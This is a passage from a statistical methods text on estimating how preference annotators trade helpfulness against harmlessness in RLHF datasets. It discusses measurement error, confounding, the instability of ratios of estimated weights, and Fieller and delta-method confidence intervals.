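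They applied this method to 80 annotators from the MultiPref dataset, using up to four early conflict pairs from each person and three criteria: helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For 78 people, some set of weights was consistent with every choice. No weights fit the choices of the other two, and with up to eight pairs per person, the number of people whose choices no weights fit rose to four. The weights consistent with the early choices settled 110 later comparisons that the criteria alone had left open, but among the 106 with a clear overall winner, they picked the wrong response 15.1% of the time. The limits on the weights reflect only what a few choices can establish, but they don't allow for mistaken choices. A logit model does, but it has to assume how often people make them.

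### Absolute rules

An annotator who always chooses the less harmful response accepts every loss of helpfulness in the data, so choices on 5-point scales show only that R is at least 4. Wider scales would raise this lower bound but still would not give a finite estimate of R.

When an annotator always chooses the more harmless response, the likelihood of a logit model has no maximum. If weights of 1 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness score the chosen response higher in every pair, doubling both weights makes the observed choices more probable, and so does each further doubling. The software stops at large values that depend on its settings. Their ratio shows only that the annotator would give up more helpfulness per unit of harmlessness than any pair required.

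Occasional mistakes hide this failure because they give the likelihood a maximum and therefore a finite ratio. An analyst can still detect the rule by checking whether annotators choose the safer response less often when it sacrifices more helpfulness. Suppose the safer response is always one point more harmless. An annotator who follows the rule but slips 10% of the time would choose it 90% of the time, whether it is one point less helpful or four. For an annotator with a true rate of 6 and a helpfulness weight of 0.30, the share would fall from 82% to 65%. A share that stays near 50% could mean that the annotator is choosing at random, as Flanigan and Si describe people doing when they cannot settle a conflict between their priorities. A logit model would then have almost no slope from which to compute a rate.

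R is also undefined for an annotator who ignores helpfulness. Transport economists meet the same problem with travellers who ignore cost. Hess notes that an ordinary logit model can represent these travellers by setting their cost weight to zero, but no finite monetary value can describe their preferences.

Pan and colleagues state that their weighted sums cannot represent vetoes or strict priorities, which need separate rules. For annotators who reject anything unsafe, one option is to add a term for whether a response counts as safe, alongside the harmlessness rating. If the term's weight grows without limit during fitting, annotators in the data never chose an unsafe response over a safe one, however much more helpful it was.

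### Errors in the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings

So far we have treated the ratings as exact. Real ratings contain errors, and errors in a rating shrink its estimated weight because some of the differences it shows between responses don't exist, so annotators can't react to them.

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences. Suppose the true weights are 0.30 on helpfulness and 0.60 on harmlessness, so the true rate is 2. Suppose also that the helpfulness differences have a reliability of 0.7, the harmlessness differences are measured without error, and the two are uncorrelated. The estimated helpfulness weight is then about 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21, and the estimated rate is 0.60 / 0.21, or about 2.9. (The arithmetic is exact in linear regression and approximate in a logit model.) Error in the helpfulness scores would make annotators seem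 considerably more protective against harm than they are, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.7, their errors would roughly cancel in the estimated rate. With reliabilities of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, the estimate would be about 1.4. If the true differences in helpfulness and harmlessness are equally spread and have a correlation of +0.5, and only the helpfulness scores contain error, a reliability of 0.7 raises the estimate to about 3.4. This happens because the harmlessness weight picks up part of the helpfulness effect that is lost to measurement error.

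In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) measured agreement between annotators with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For overall preferences on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", kappa was 0.489 in the raw data. They then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Much of this increase comes from deleting disagreement, so an analyst who used agreement in the cleaned data as the reliability of a typical annotator would correct the rate by too little.

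Discarding pairs with weak preferences removes evidence about R, the rate at which annotators trade helpfulness against harmlessness. Wang and colleagues excluded the 22% of pairs with an average preference of zero, and Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the crowdworker's preference was stronger than the weakest available option. When one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, a weak preference suggests that the trade-off between them is close to R. Removing these pairs makes annotators look more decisive and inflates the estimated weights on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Under the logit model, it does not change the trade-off at which annotators split evenly, but it leaves fewer observations near that point.

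Independent ratings are a better remedy. If two people score each response separately, the analyst can use their agreement to estimate how reliable a single score is and correct the weights. Econometricians often use one person's scores as an instrument for the other's, so only the variation the two sets share contributes to the estimate. The method fails if both raters make the same mistakes, as they might after reading the same advice from a language model.

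### Length, style and other omitted qualities

Annotators also react to qualities that the model leaves out. Suppose they prefer longer responses, with a weight of 0.20 per hundred words. Suppose also that each extra point of helpfulness tends to come with 50 more words, and each extra point of harmlessness with 25 fewer, since refusals are short. If the analyst omits length, the helpfulness weight absorbs part of the preference for length and rises by 0.10 to about 0.40, while the harmlessness weight falls by 0.05 to 0.55. The estimated rate is then about 1.4 instead of 2.

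An omitted quality that is unrelated to the two ratings does less harm. It acts as extra noise and shrinks both weights by about the same factor, so their ratio changes little. A response's position on the screen should be unrelated to the ratings if the order is random. In the data from Wang and colleagues, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because of a recency effect or because stronger models more often wrote the second response, in which case position is related to quality. A constant in the model accounts for an overall preference for one position.

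Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that leaving out any quality that influences choices and is correlated with the others will bias the estimates, and they doubt that anyone could list and label every such quality. But adding a control can also change what the exchange rate means. Ji and colleagues told their annotators to count richer information as more helpful and, when two responses contain the same information, to prefer the shorter one, so length is partly a component of helpfulness. If an analyst holds length constant, the rate measures how annotators trade only the rest of helpfulness against harmlessness.

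### Component labels that rationalise the verdict

The relevant judgments are the annotator's own views of how helpful and harmful the responses were, which is a reason to take all the labels from the same person. But people who have decided which response they like may then describe it as better in every respect.

Pan and colleagues looked at comparisons in which one response was judged at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one, and counted how often the annotator's overall label favored the other response. When they used the annotator's own judgments on the criteria, this happened in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). When they used the average from the three other people who had judged the pair, it happened in 780 (28.8%). Substituting a single other person's judgments produced a gap of similar size, so averaging was not the cause.

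One explanation is that people see different things in the same response and choose consistently with what they see. In that case, the annotator's own component labels are the right ones to use, and other people's are a noisy substitute. Another explanation is that each annotator adjusts their own labels to agree with one another. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for which labels to use.

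Having annotators score responses before choosing between them does not ensure that the scores are independent of the choice. Wang and colleagues had annotators score each response on helpfulness and four other qualities, then state an overall preference. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. Perhaps helpfulness was nearly all that mattered for those prompts, but annotators could also have formed a favourite while reading and scored accordingly. The preferences did contain some information that the helpfulness scores lacked, since annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

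Estimating the rate R becomes harder in two ways when annotators adjust their helpfulness and harmlessness ratings to fit their overall verdict. First, pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other more harmless get recorded as pairs in which one response is better on both, so the data no longer contain those trade-offs. Second, if the preferred response gains about equally on both scales, the two estimated weights move closer together, and the estimate of a true rate of 2 moves towards 1. Having one group rate the responses and another give the overall verdicts prevents this but adds measurement error. Repeated independent ratings can correct for that error, whereas no comparable correction exists for ratings adjusted to fit a verdict.

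### Units and utilities that are not linear

Because R depends on the rating scales, analysts have to convert rates to the same scales before comparing them. This is easy to forget when ratings are standardised. If an analyst divides each rating by its standard deviation, the rate is measured in that dataset's standard deviations, so it changes when new prompts make responses vary more in harmfulness, even if the annotators' values stay the same.

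Scores from trained models have a less visible problem: their units depend on how noisy the labels were. In the helpfulness model that Dai and colleagues trained, a point is roughly one unit of log-odds that an annotator will call a response more helpful. Noisier helpfulness judgments would have compressed the scores, so each point would have represented a larger real difference. Noise in the cost labels affects the cost scale separately, so this time the noise does not cancel. Dai and colleagues also penalised large scores in the second and third rounds of training, which shrinks the scale a little. An exchange rate between such scores can be useful for steering that system, but it should not be compared with a rate from a different pair of models.

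The rate may also differ from one response to another. Hess defines a valuation as a ratio of partial derivatives, meaning the effect on utility of a tiny change in one attribute divided by the effect of a tiny change in the other. When utility is a weighted sum of the two ratings, this is just bS/bH everywhere. Suppose instead that each further point of helpfulness matters less than the one before, and that utility depends on the logarithm of helpfulness:

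U = bH × ln(H) + bS × S, which gives R = (bS / bH) × H.

With bS/bH at 0.5, the rate is 1 for a response with a helpfulness of 2 and 2 for a response with a helpfulness of 4, because people give up helpfulness more readily when they have more of it. These rates apply only to very small changes. Starting from a helpfulness of 4, the annotator would give up about 1.6 points for a whole extra point of harmlessness, rather than 2, because each point of helpfulness matters more as helpfulness falls. An analyst who fits a straight line to these choices will get an average rate that depends on which responses are in the sample.

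The harmlessness scale is at least as likely to be uneven. Ji and colleagues sort unsafe responses into three levels of severity. Minor harm includes slight personal discomfort, moderate harm can include the death of an individual, and severe harm can involve large-scale casualties. An analyst who codes these levels as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the two steps are equally important, which is hard to believe. Estimating a separate weight for each step would avoid this assumption, but the data would then need conflict pairs with several different helpfulness gaps for every step.

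### HH-RLHF: two tasks and no trade-off

In HH-RLHF, workers judged helpfulness and harmfulness in separate tasks, so nobody had to say whether a gain in harmlessness was worth a loss of helpfulness.

Suppose an analyst nevertheless obtains ratings for all the responses and fits a model to each task. The weight from the helpfulness task measures how strongly choices follow the helpfulness rating, relative to the noise in that task. The weight from the harmfulness task does the same for harm, with the sign reversed. Dividing the harm weight by the helpfulness weight therefore compares how consistently workers applied two different instructions. If workers in the harmfulness task became twice as consistent, the supposed exchange rate would double, even if nobody cared more about harm.

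Pooling the tasks does not help, because the weights then depend on the mix of pairs. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons over the whole project, and nearly all the data collected after the initial batch were about helpfulness.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the same dataset to illustrate confounding. An annotator's goal determines both the kind of prompt and the standard for judging the responses, so their effects are hard to separate. They used a version extended with artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as harmlessness judgments on ordinary requests for help. This let them vary how often prompt and goal matched, from half the time to always, as in the original. When the two always matched in training, all three types of reward model did well on matched cases, but their accuracy on mismatched ones was just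 below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as mismatched cases became more common in training, and rose further with a model designed to ignore the type of prompt.

Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so prediction may still be possible when they are not met. For R, however, even a complete set of component labels would not be enough, because the labels don't show how anyone would resolve a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers could collect this information by randomly assigning new annotators to prompts, showing them the existing response pairs, and asking which response is better overall.

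### PKU-SafeRLHF: shared pairs, but no helpfulness points

PKU-SafeRLHF comes much closer to what an analyst needs because it has component and overall labels for the same pairs. Without a logit model, an analyst can count the conflict pairs, calculate how often the overall label went to the safer response, and use the severity levels to check whether this happens more often when the other response is severely harmful than when the harm is minor.

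With a logit model, the analyst can also estimate how much a step in severity is worth compared with being the more helpful response. This is a kind of exchange rate, but its unit is a win on helpfulness by any margin. The dataset has no helpfulness ratings, so the analyst doesn't know how much more helpful the riskier response was in each conflict pair. If annotators chose the safer response 70% of the time, they might have a high R, or the riskier responses might have been only slightly more helpful. The human labels alone therefore don't identify R in helpfulness points.

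In the HelpSteer2 data that Wang and colleagues used, by contrast, annotators gave a graded overall preference and scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they did not score harmlessness.

An analyst could try to fill in the missing helpfulness points for PKU-SafeRLHF with a reward model trained on its helpfulness labels. The rate would then be in that model's units, and errors in the model's scores would tend to inflate the rate. These errors could be substantial, because the reward models that Dai and colleagues trained on a related dataset ranked 74% to 78% of test pairs correctly.

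Three features of the annotation process would also affect the result. Annotators gave the overall labels in the same stage as the component labels, with the safety labels and GPT-4's analysis in front of them, although Ji and colleagues describe the overall labels as trading off helpfulness and harmlessness from scratch. Annotators may therefore have chosen some labels to justify others, and an error by GPT-4 could affect all the labels at once. The guidelines also make accuracy the first priority within helpfulness, so a correct answer beats an incorrect one however informative the incorrect one is, and a smooth scale of helpfulness points fits that rule poorly.

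According to the guidelines, a response to a dangerous request, such as how to build a bomb, becomes less safe as it becomes more correct and informative. If the two moved in strict proportion, the ratio of helpfulness gained to harmlessness lost would be the same in every conflict pair. The researchers reduced this risk, perhaps without intending to, by generating ten candidates for the second response and choosing from the three least similar to the first. To check whether the ratio varies enough, independent raters could score a few thousand of the conflict pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their scores would also supply the missing helpfulness points, and these pairs already have overall labels.

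## Why a ratio of two estimated weights is unstable

Even when a dataset identifies the exchange rate R, a single estimate of it can be badly wrong, because it is a ratio of two noisy weights. If the helpfulness weight, the denominator, is small compared with its standard error, an unlucky sample can bring its estimate close to zero, which makes the estimate of R very large.

In the invented example, the weights are 0.60 for harmlessness and 0.30 for helpfulness, with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.12. Moving the harmlessness weight by one standard error changes the rate from 2 to 1.5 or 2.5. Moving the helpfulness weight by one standard error has a larger and lopsided effect, since the rate falls to 1.4 at a weight of 0.42 and rises to 3.3 at 0.18. At two standard errors below the estimate, the helpfulness weight is 0.06 and the rate is 10. At three, the weight is −0.06 and the rate is −10.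 Despite their opposite signs, the rates 10 and −10 both describe annotators who care about harmlessness and hardly respond to helpfulness.

Changing a few labels is enough to cause such a shift. Standard errors of this size could come from about 370 pairs. If eight annotators who chose between two equally harmless responses, one point apart in helpfulness, had picked the less helpful one instead of the more helpful one, the helpfulness weight would fall to about 0.19. The harmlessness weight, whose estimate tends to move with it, would fall to about 0.53, so the rate would rise from 2 to nearly 3. Sixteen such changes would push the rate above 6, and a few more would turn it negative.

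Schweder and Hjort (2002), in *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, discuss a real example of this problem from economics. An index of monetary conditions for Norway requires the weight of the interest rate relative to the exchange rate. The two regression coefficients were 0.349 and 0.163, a ratio of about 2.1, but each was only about two standard errors from zero. Changing the denominator by up to one standard error in either direction gives ratios from 1.4 to 4.7, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from zero to infinity.

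### The distribution of the estimated rate

Suppose the true weights are those of the example and many analysts repeat the study. Their estimates of each weight will roughly follow a normal distribution, but their estimates of the rate R will not. As long as bH is positive, the estimated rate is above 4 when bS − 4 × bH is positive. That difference is also normal, so the probability is easy to calculate. About 7% of the analysts would report a rate above 4, 1% a rate above 10, and 0.6% a negative rate.

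Caginalp and Caginalp (2018) prove in *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables And Application to Asset Price Fat Tails* that the density of such a ratio eventually falls in proportion to 1/x², whatever the means and variances of the two normal variables. The chance of an estimate above x then falls only in proportion to 1/x, so an estimate above 200 is half as likely as one above 100. Estimates between 200 and 400 are half as common as those between 100 and 200 but twice as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the average. Each further doubling adds that amount again, and the sum grows without limit. The estimated rate therefore has no finite mean or variance. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007) point out in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* that an estimator without a mean cannot be unbiased.

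When labels are split into batches, it is safer to average the weights across batches and divide once than to compute a rate for each batch and average the rates. Smaller batches have noisier denominators, and one denominator near zero can dominate the average of the rates. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, simulated a procedure similar to averaging the rates and found that its confidence limits became less reliable in larger samples, because the limits narrowed around a biased value. Trimming the extreme ratios reduced the noise but left the bias.

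The ratio's lack of a mean matters little when the denominator is far from zero. *Ratios of Normal Variables* (Marsaglia, 2006) gives an example in which the denominator is eight standard deviations from zero, and the ratio is almost indistinguishable from a normal variable with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10. *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio* (2024) reports a similar result for Hake's ratio, which is used to measure how much students learn. That ratio has no finite moments in theory, but its distribution in real data is typically close to normal.

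Marsaglia's rule of thumb uses two numbers. One, b, is the denominator's distance from zero in standard errors. The other, a, is the numerator's distance after removing the part that moves with the denominator:

a = (bS/SE(bS) − ρ × bH/SE(bH)) / √(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. The ratio is approximately normal if b is above 4 and a is below about 2.26. In the invented example, b is 2.5 and a is 3.2, so both conditions fail. Franz's looser rule, for 95% confidence limits, asks for a denominator with a standard error below a third of its value. The example fails that too, since 0.12 is 40% of 0.30.

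### What makes the denominator weak

When annotators' choices are close to even odds, the standard error of the helpfulness weight is about

SE(bH) = 1 / √(0.25 × n × v × (1 − r²)).

Here n is the number of pairs, v is the variance of the helpfulness differences, and r is the correlation between the helpfulness and harmlessness differences. The 0.25 is p × (1 − p) at even odds. For pairs on which 90% of annotators agree, that product is 0.09, so each label contributes about a third as much information. Doubling every helpfulness difference quadruples v, which helps as much as collecting four times as many labels.

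The last factor, 1 − r², is the share of the variation in helpfulness differences that harmlessness differences do not predict. Only this share allows the model to attribute a choice to helpfulness in particular. With 1,000 pairs, a variance of 1 and a true helpfulness weight of 0.30, the formula gives:

| Correlation r | Standard error | t-ratio (weight / standard error) | Pairs needed for a t-ratio of 4 |
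|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 4.7 | 710 |
| −0.65 | 0.083 | 3.6 | 1,230 |
| −0.9 | 0.145 | 2.1 | 3,740 |

A positive correlation of the same size would give the same standard errors but make R less accurate. Errors in the two weights tend to go in the same direction when r is negative, so they partly cancel in the ratio, but they tend to go in opposite directions when r is positive. If the true rate is 2 and both differences have a variance of 1, the typical error in R, leaving aside extreme samples, is about 0.47 at r = 0, 0.43 at r = −0.65 and 0.76 at r = +0.65. A moderate negative correlation therefore does little harm to the typical estimate. The harm comes from extreme samples. At r = −0.9, about 2% of samples would give a negative helpfulness weight.

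### How strongly the two qualities are correlated

Published correlations between helpfulness and harmlessness scores are strongly negative. Lee, Cho and Park (2026, *Which Preferences to Train On?*) scored a fine-tuned language model's answers to test prompts with two reward models, one for each quality. The rank correlation between the scores was −0.65 on HH-RLHF prompts and −0.66 on BeaverTails prompts. The two reward models ranked only 26% of response pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 26% figure adds little independent evidence, because it is close to what a correlation of −0.65 implies for pairs drawn at random from the pool.

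*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports rank correlations between helpfulness and harmlessness scores of −0.51 on HH-RLHF and −0.61 on SafeRLHF, for responses from Phi-2, a small language model. The reward models agreed with human labels on 73% to 78% of test pairs, and independent errors in their scores would pull a correlation towards zero. Other errors could exaggerate it, since a scorer that treats needless refusals as especially harmless will make the two qualities seem more opposed than they are. Lee and colleagues found that their harmlessness model rewarded refusals of innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, while a second harmlessness model penalised those refusals.

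These correlations compare scores across responses to different prompts, whereas the r in the formula compares score differences between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a chatbot complies with dangerous requests, which earns high helpfulness and low harmlessness scores, and gives vague but harmless answers to personal questions. Across all its responses, the correlation will be negative. But if the better-written of two responses to each prompt is both more helpful and less harmful, r will be positive.

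Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured both things for seven qualities paired with helpfulness. They computed the correlation across a model's responses to different prompts, and the conflict rate as the share of response pairs in which the two qualities favoured different responses, leaving out ties. Humans scored the response pairs in HelpSteer, and GPT-4 scored those in UltraFeedback:

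| Quality paired with helpfulness | Dataset | Correlation across responses | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.98 | 3% |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.91 | 7% |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.10 | 20% |
| Verbosity | HelpSteer | −0.16 | 23% |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 0.88 | 16% |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.85 | 18% |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.81 | 19% |

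Complexity and truthfulness conflict with helpfulness almost equally often, though their correlations with it are 0.10 and 0.81, respectively. Verbosity correlates negatively with helpfulness across responses, but within pairs the wordier response was the more helpful one 77% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because a reward model scored the responses used for the correlations. When Tsoi and Dönmez treat brevity rather than verbosity as desirable, the conflict rate becomes 77%. They do not report a conflict rate for helpfulness and harmlessness.

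An analyst with component labels, such as those in PKU-SafeRLHF, can roughly estimate r from the conflict rate, which is the share of pairs where the more helpful response is the less harmless one. If the differences are roughly bell-shaped and the order of the responses is random, r is about cos(π × conflict rate). A conflict rate of 50% implies no correlation, 73% implies about −0.65, and 23% implies about +0.75.

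### Partial remedies

Analysts can report the same two weights in ways that are less sensitive to a weak denominator. The table keeps the harmlessness weight at 0.60 and moves the helpfulness weight in steps of one standard error:

| bH | R = bS/bH | Other numeraire, bH/bS | Log of R | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 48° |
| 0.42 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 55° |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 63° |
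| 0.18 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 73° |
| 0.06 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 84° |
| −0.06 | −10 | −0.10 | undefined | 96° |

Hess notes that any attribute can be the numeraire, so an analyst can instead divide bH by bS, which gives the number of harmlessness points annotators would give up for one more point of helpfulness. The new denominator, bS, is four standard errors from zero, compared with 2.5 for bH, so it satisfies Franz's rule and is right at the limit of Marsaglia's. If annotators ignore helpfulness, the new ratio is simply zero. But the switch helps only because these annotators respond more reliably to harmlessness than to helpfulness. With annotators who barely notice harm, it would make the ratio less stable. Recovering R requires inverting the new ratio, which brings the instability back. If analysts choose the numeraire after seeing which weight is stronger, they will report different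 quantities for different datasets.

Taking the log of the ratio compresses large values, and swapping the numerator and denominator only reverses its sign. *The distribution of the ratio of products of independent zero mean normal random variables* (2026) shows why the log has lighter tails, even when both normal variables are centred on zero. The ratio has no mean, but its absolute value raised to any positive power below 1 does. Since the log grows more slowly than any such power, it has a finite mean and variance. But negative ratios have no log, and an analyst who drops them, for example when summarising simulated estimates, discards the cases in which the estimated denominator has the wrong sign.

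If the two weights are plotted as a point, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical one, R is the slope of the line from the origin to that point, as in the geometric account by von Luxburg and Franz. The line's angle is an alternative summary. As the helpfulness weight crosses zero, the slope jumps from large positive values to large negative ones, while the angle moves smoothly through 90 degrees. Schweder and Hjort attribute infinite confidence regions for ratios to this jump. However, angles are harder to interpret than ratios, and they also depend on the rating scales. Scoring harmlessness out of ten would move the angle in the example from 63 to about 45 degrees. If both weights are near zero, the angle is as arbitrary as the ratio.

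Researchers can estimate the denominator more precisely by designing pairs that vary how much helpfulness the safer response loses for each point of harmlessness it gains. Suppose they build 1,000 conflict pairs in which the safer response loses one, two, three or four points of helpfulness and gains one or two points of harmlessness, with all eight combinations equally common. The helpfulness lost per point of harmlessness then ranges from 0.5 to 4 points. The differences are strongly correlated, at −0.87, but the helpfulness differences also have a large variance, 7.5, which helps offset this. A helpfulness weight of 0.30 would have a t-ratio of about 6.5, and the typical error in R would be about 0.15, roughly a third of its size in the earlier calculation with the same number of pairs and a correlation of −0.65.

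Such pairs are hard to produce because a four-point gap requires one response at the top of the helpfulness scale and another at the bottom. If researchers select pairs because their ratings are far apart, some of those gaps will be rating errors, so a second group of raters should score the selected pairs again. If annotators place almost no value on helpfulness, no design can make the estimate of R stable, because a larger or better sample would only make researchers more certain that the denominator is close to zero.

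## Confidence intervals for the exchange rate

The estimated exchange rate in the invented example is 2, but other rates would fit the same labels almost as well. Common methods give different ranges for these rates. One gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 3.37 and another gives 1.08 to 7.31, so a rate of 5 is well outside the first interval but inside the second.

### The delta method

Most analysts use the delta method, partly because commercial software often includes it, as Gatta, Marcucci and Scaccia note in *Willingness to pay confidence interval estimation methods* (2014). It treats the ratio as a straight-line function of the two weights near their estimates. Suppose the estimated harmlessness weight is off by a small amount eS and the helpfulness weight by eH. The estimated rate is then off by about

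(eS − R × eH) / bH.

An error in the helpfulness weight counts R times as much as an error in the harmlessness weight, and a small bH magnifies both. Squaring this expression and averaging over repeated samples gives the variance of the estimated rate:

Var(R) ≈ [Var(bS) − 2R × Cov(bS, bH) + R² × Var(bH)] / bH².

In the example, the standard errors are 0.15 for harmlessness and 0.12 for helpfulness, so the variances are 0.0225 and 0.0144. The covariance is the correlation times both standard errors, 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.009. Therefore

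Var(R) ≈ [0.0225 − 0.0360 + 0.0576] / 0.09 = 0.49,

and the standard error is 0.70. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 2, from 0.63 to 3.37.

The covariance makes a large difference to the standard error, which would be 0.94 with uncorrelated estimates and 1.14 with a correlation of −0.5. Readers can't calculate an interval for R from a paper that reports the two weights and their standard errors but not the covariance.

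The delta-method interval is always symmetric around the estimate. But when the helpfulness weight is imprecise, errors in it affect the rate unevenly, so an accurate interval should extend further above the estimate than below it.

### Fieller's method

The statistician E. C. Fieller avoided the ratio altogether. If the true exchange rate is R, then bS − R × bH equals zero. For any candidate rate, an analyst can test whether this is so, using the estimated weights:

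t(R) = (bS − R × bH) / √[Var(bS) − 2R × Cov(bS, bH) + R² × Var(bH)].

The numerator of this fraction is a linear combination of the two weights, so it is normally distributed whenever they are, even though their ratio isn't. The Fieller interval contains every value of R for which t(R) lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

The delta method amounts to the same test, except that it calculates the standard error once, at the estimated rate, and uses it for every candidate rate. In the example, that standard error is 0.21.

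| Candidate rate | bS − R × bH | Standard error at that rate | Fieller t | Delta t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 2.18 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.43 | −1.41 | −2.86 |
| 7 | −1.50 | 0.78 | −1.93 | −7.14 |

The shortcut gives an interval that includes an exchange rate of 1, which is inconsistent with the labels, and excludes a rate of 4 that fits them.

There is no need to test candidates one by one. Squaring the condition and collecting terms gives a quadratic inequality,

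[bH² − 3.84 Var(bH)] R² − 2 [bS × bH − 3.84 Cov(bS, bH)] R + [bS² − 3.84 Var(bS)] ≤ 0,

where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. With the numbers from the example it becomes

0.0347 R² − 0.2909 R + 0.2736 ≤ 0,

which holds for rates between 1.08 and 7.31. The upper limit is 5.3 above the estimate and the lower limit only 0.9 below it.

### Intervals without an upper limit

As the candidate rate grows, the Fieller t approaches −bH/SE(bH), which is −2.5 in the example. The interval has an upper limit only because this value is just beyond −1.96. If the standard error of the helpfulness weight were 0.18 instead of 0.12, with the correlation still at 0.5, the weight's t-ratio would be 1.67 and the test could no longer reject very large rates. Fieller's set would then consist of all rates below −8.4 and all rates above 0.95.

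Very large positive and very large negative rates describe nearly the same annotators, so the two pieces of the set join where the helpfulness weight passes through zero. An analyst who assumes that annotators don't dislike helpfulness can drop the negative piece and report that the rate is at least 0.95.

The delta interval in this case runs from −0.05 to 4.05. It includes a rate of zero, which would mean annotators put no value on harmlessness, even though the harmlessness weight is four standard errors from zero. It excludes a rate of 10, although the Fieller t for that rate is only −1.39.

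The set can take a third shape, the whole number line. If the standard error of the harmlessness weight were also larger, at 0.40, neither weight would differ significantly from zero, and no candidate rate would fail the test. The delta method would still give a bounded interval, from −0.5 to 4.5.

Fieller's set is an ordinary interval when the helpfulness weight differs significantly from zero. Otherwise it is either all values outside an interval or the whole real line. A set that excludes an interval is usually still informative, as the lower limit of 0.95 shows. When the set is the whole line, the data don't rule out any exchange rate at the chosen confidence level.

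Critics find it embarrassing that a 95% set can cover every possible value, since anyone can be 100% confident that such a set contains the true one. Schweder and Hjort don't consider this a defect, and recommend lowering the confidence level until the data support a useful statement. In their Norwegian example, where the 95% interval ran from zero to infinity, no informative interval can have more than 93.7% confidence. In the invented example with the standard error of 0.18, an 80% Fieller interval runs from 1.2 to 7.4, which a reader may find more useful than a 95% set with no upper limit. An analyst who lowers the level should say so and explain why.

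### Changing the numeraire

With harmlessness as the numeraire, the estimated rate in the example is 0.5 harmlessness points per point of helpfulness, with a delta standard error of 0.175 and a delta interval from 0.16 to 0.84. Converted back into helpfulness points per point of harmlessness, the interval runs from 1.19 to 6.37, whereas the delta interval calculated directly ran from 0.63 to 3.37. Only the direct interval includes 1, the rate at which annotators value the two qualities equally. An analyst who wanted to argue that annotators might do so could therefore choose helpfulness as the numeraire, with the same labels and model.

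Fieller's method doesn't have this problem, because bS − R × bH = 0 and bH − (1/R) × bS = 0 are the same hypothesis. Its interval for the inverse rate, 1/R, runs from 0.14 to 0.93, and inverting those limits gives back the limits for R, 1.08 and 7.31. With the larger standard error, the set for R is in two pieces, but 1/R has a single interval, from −0.12 to 1.06 harmlessness points per point of helpfulness. When bH may be zero, reporting the inverse rate is probably the clearest way to show what the labels imply.

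Applying the delta method to the logarithm of the rate also gives consistent answers when the rate is inverted. The standard error of the log is 0.70 / 2 = 0.35, and converting the interval back to the original scale gives 1.01 to 3.97. This corrects the lower limit but leaves the upper limit far below Fieller's.

### Why no method can always give a finite interval

If the helpfulness weight may be arbitrarily close to zero, no method can produce intervals that are always finite and still contain the true rate 95% of the time. Gleser and Hwang proved a general form of this result in 1987, and Dufour extended it to a wider class of econometric models in 1997.

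Any method that always gives a finite interval can have coverage close to zero, however large the sample. When annotators ignore helpfulness completely, the method's upper limits will vary across repeated samples, but since they are all finite, almost all of them will fall below some number, say 1,000. A second group of annotators might give helpfulness a positive weight so small that their true rate is 2,000. Their choices will be almost indistinguishable from those of the first group, so the method will give almost the same intervals, and nearly all of them will miss 2,000. If that weight isn't small enough to make the two groups this similar, a smaller one will be, and it only moves the true rate further above 1,000.

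The analyst can still get a finite interval by assuming, for example, that the helpfulness weight is at least 0.05. This may be reasonable when annotators have been told to reward helpfulness. But the upper limit then depends partly on that assumption, and the analyst should tell readers so.

### Profile likelihood, resampling and posterior medians

Profile likelihood applies Fieller's idea to the logit model. For a candidate rate R, the analyst combines the two ratings of each response into one score, helpfulness + R × harmlessness, and fits a model with a single weight on the difference in scores. The interval includes R if this model's log-likelihood is within 1.92 of that of the best unrestricted fit. Gatta and colleagues give a procedure that finds each limit by repeatedly halving the search range. Like Fieller's set, the interval can be unbounded. This happens when dropping helpfulness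 from the model lowers the log-likelihood by less than 1.92.

This method uses the actual shape of the likelihood, while Fieller's uses only its curvature at the best fit. Hess points out that the limits also don't depend on how the analyst parameterizes the model. In complicated models the repeated fitting is slow and can get stuck at local optima, but a logit model with two weights fits quickly and its likelihood has a single peak.

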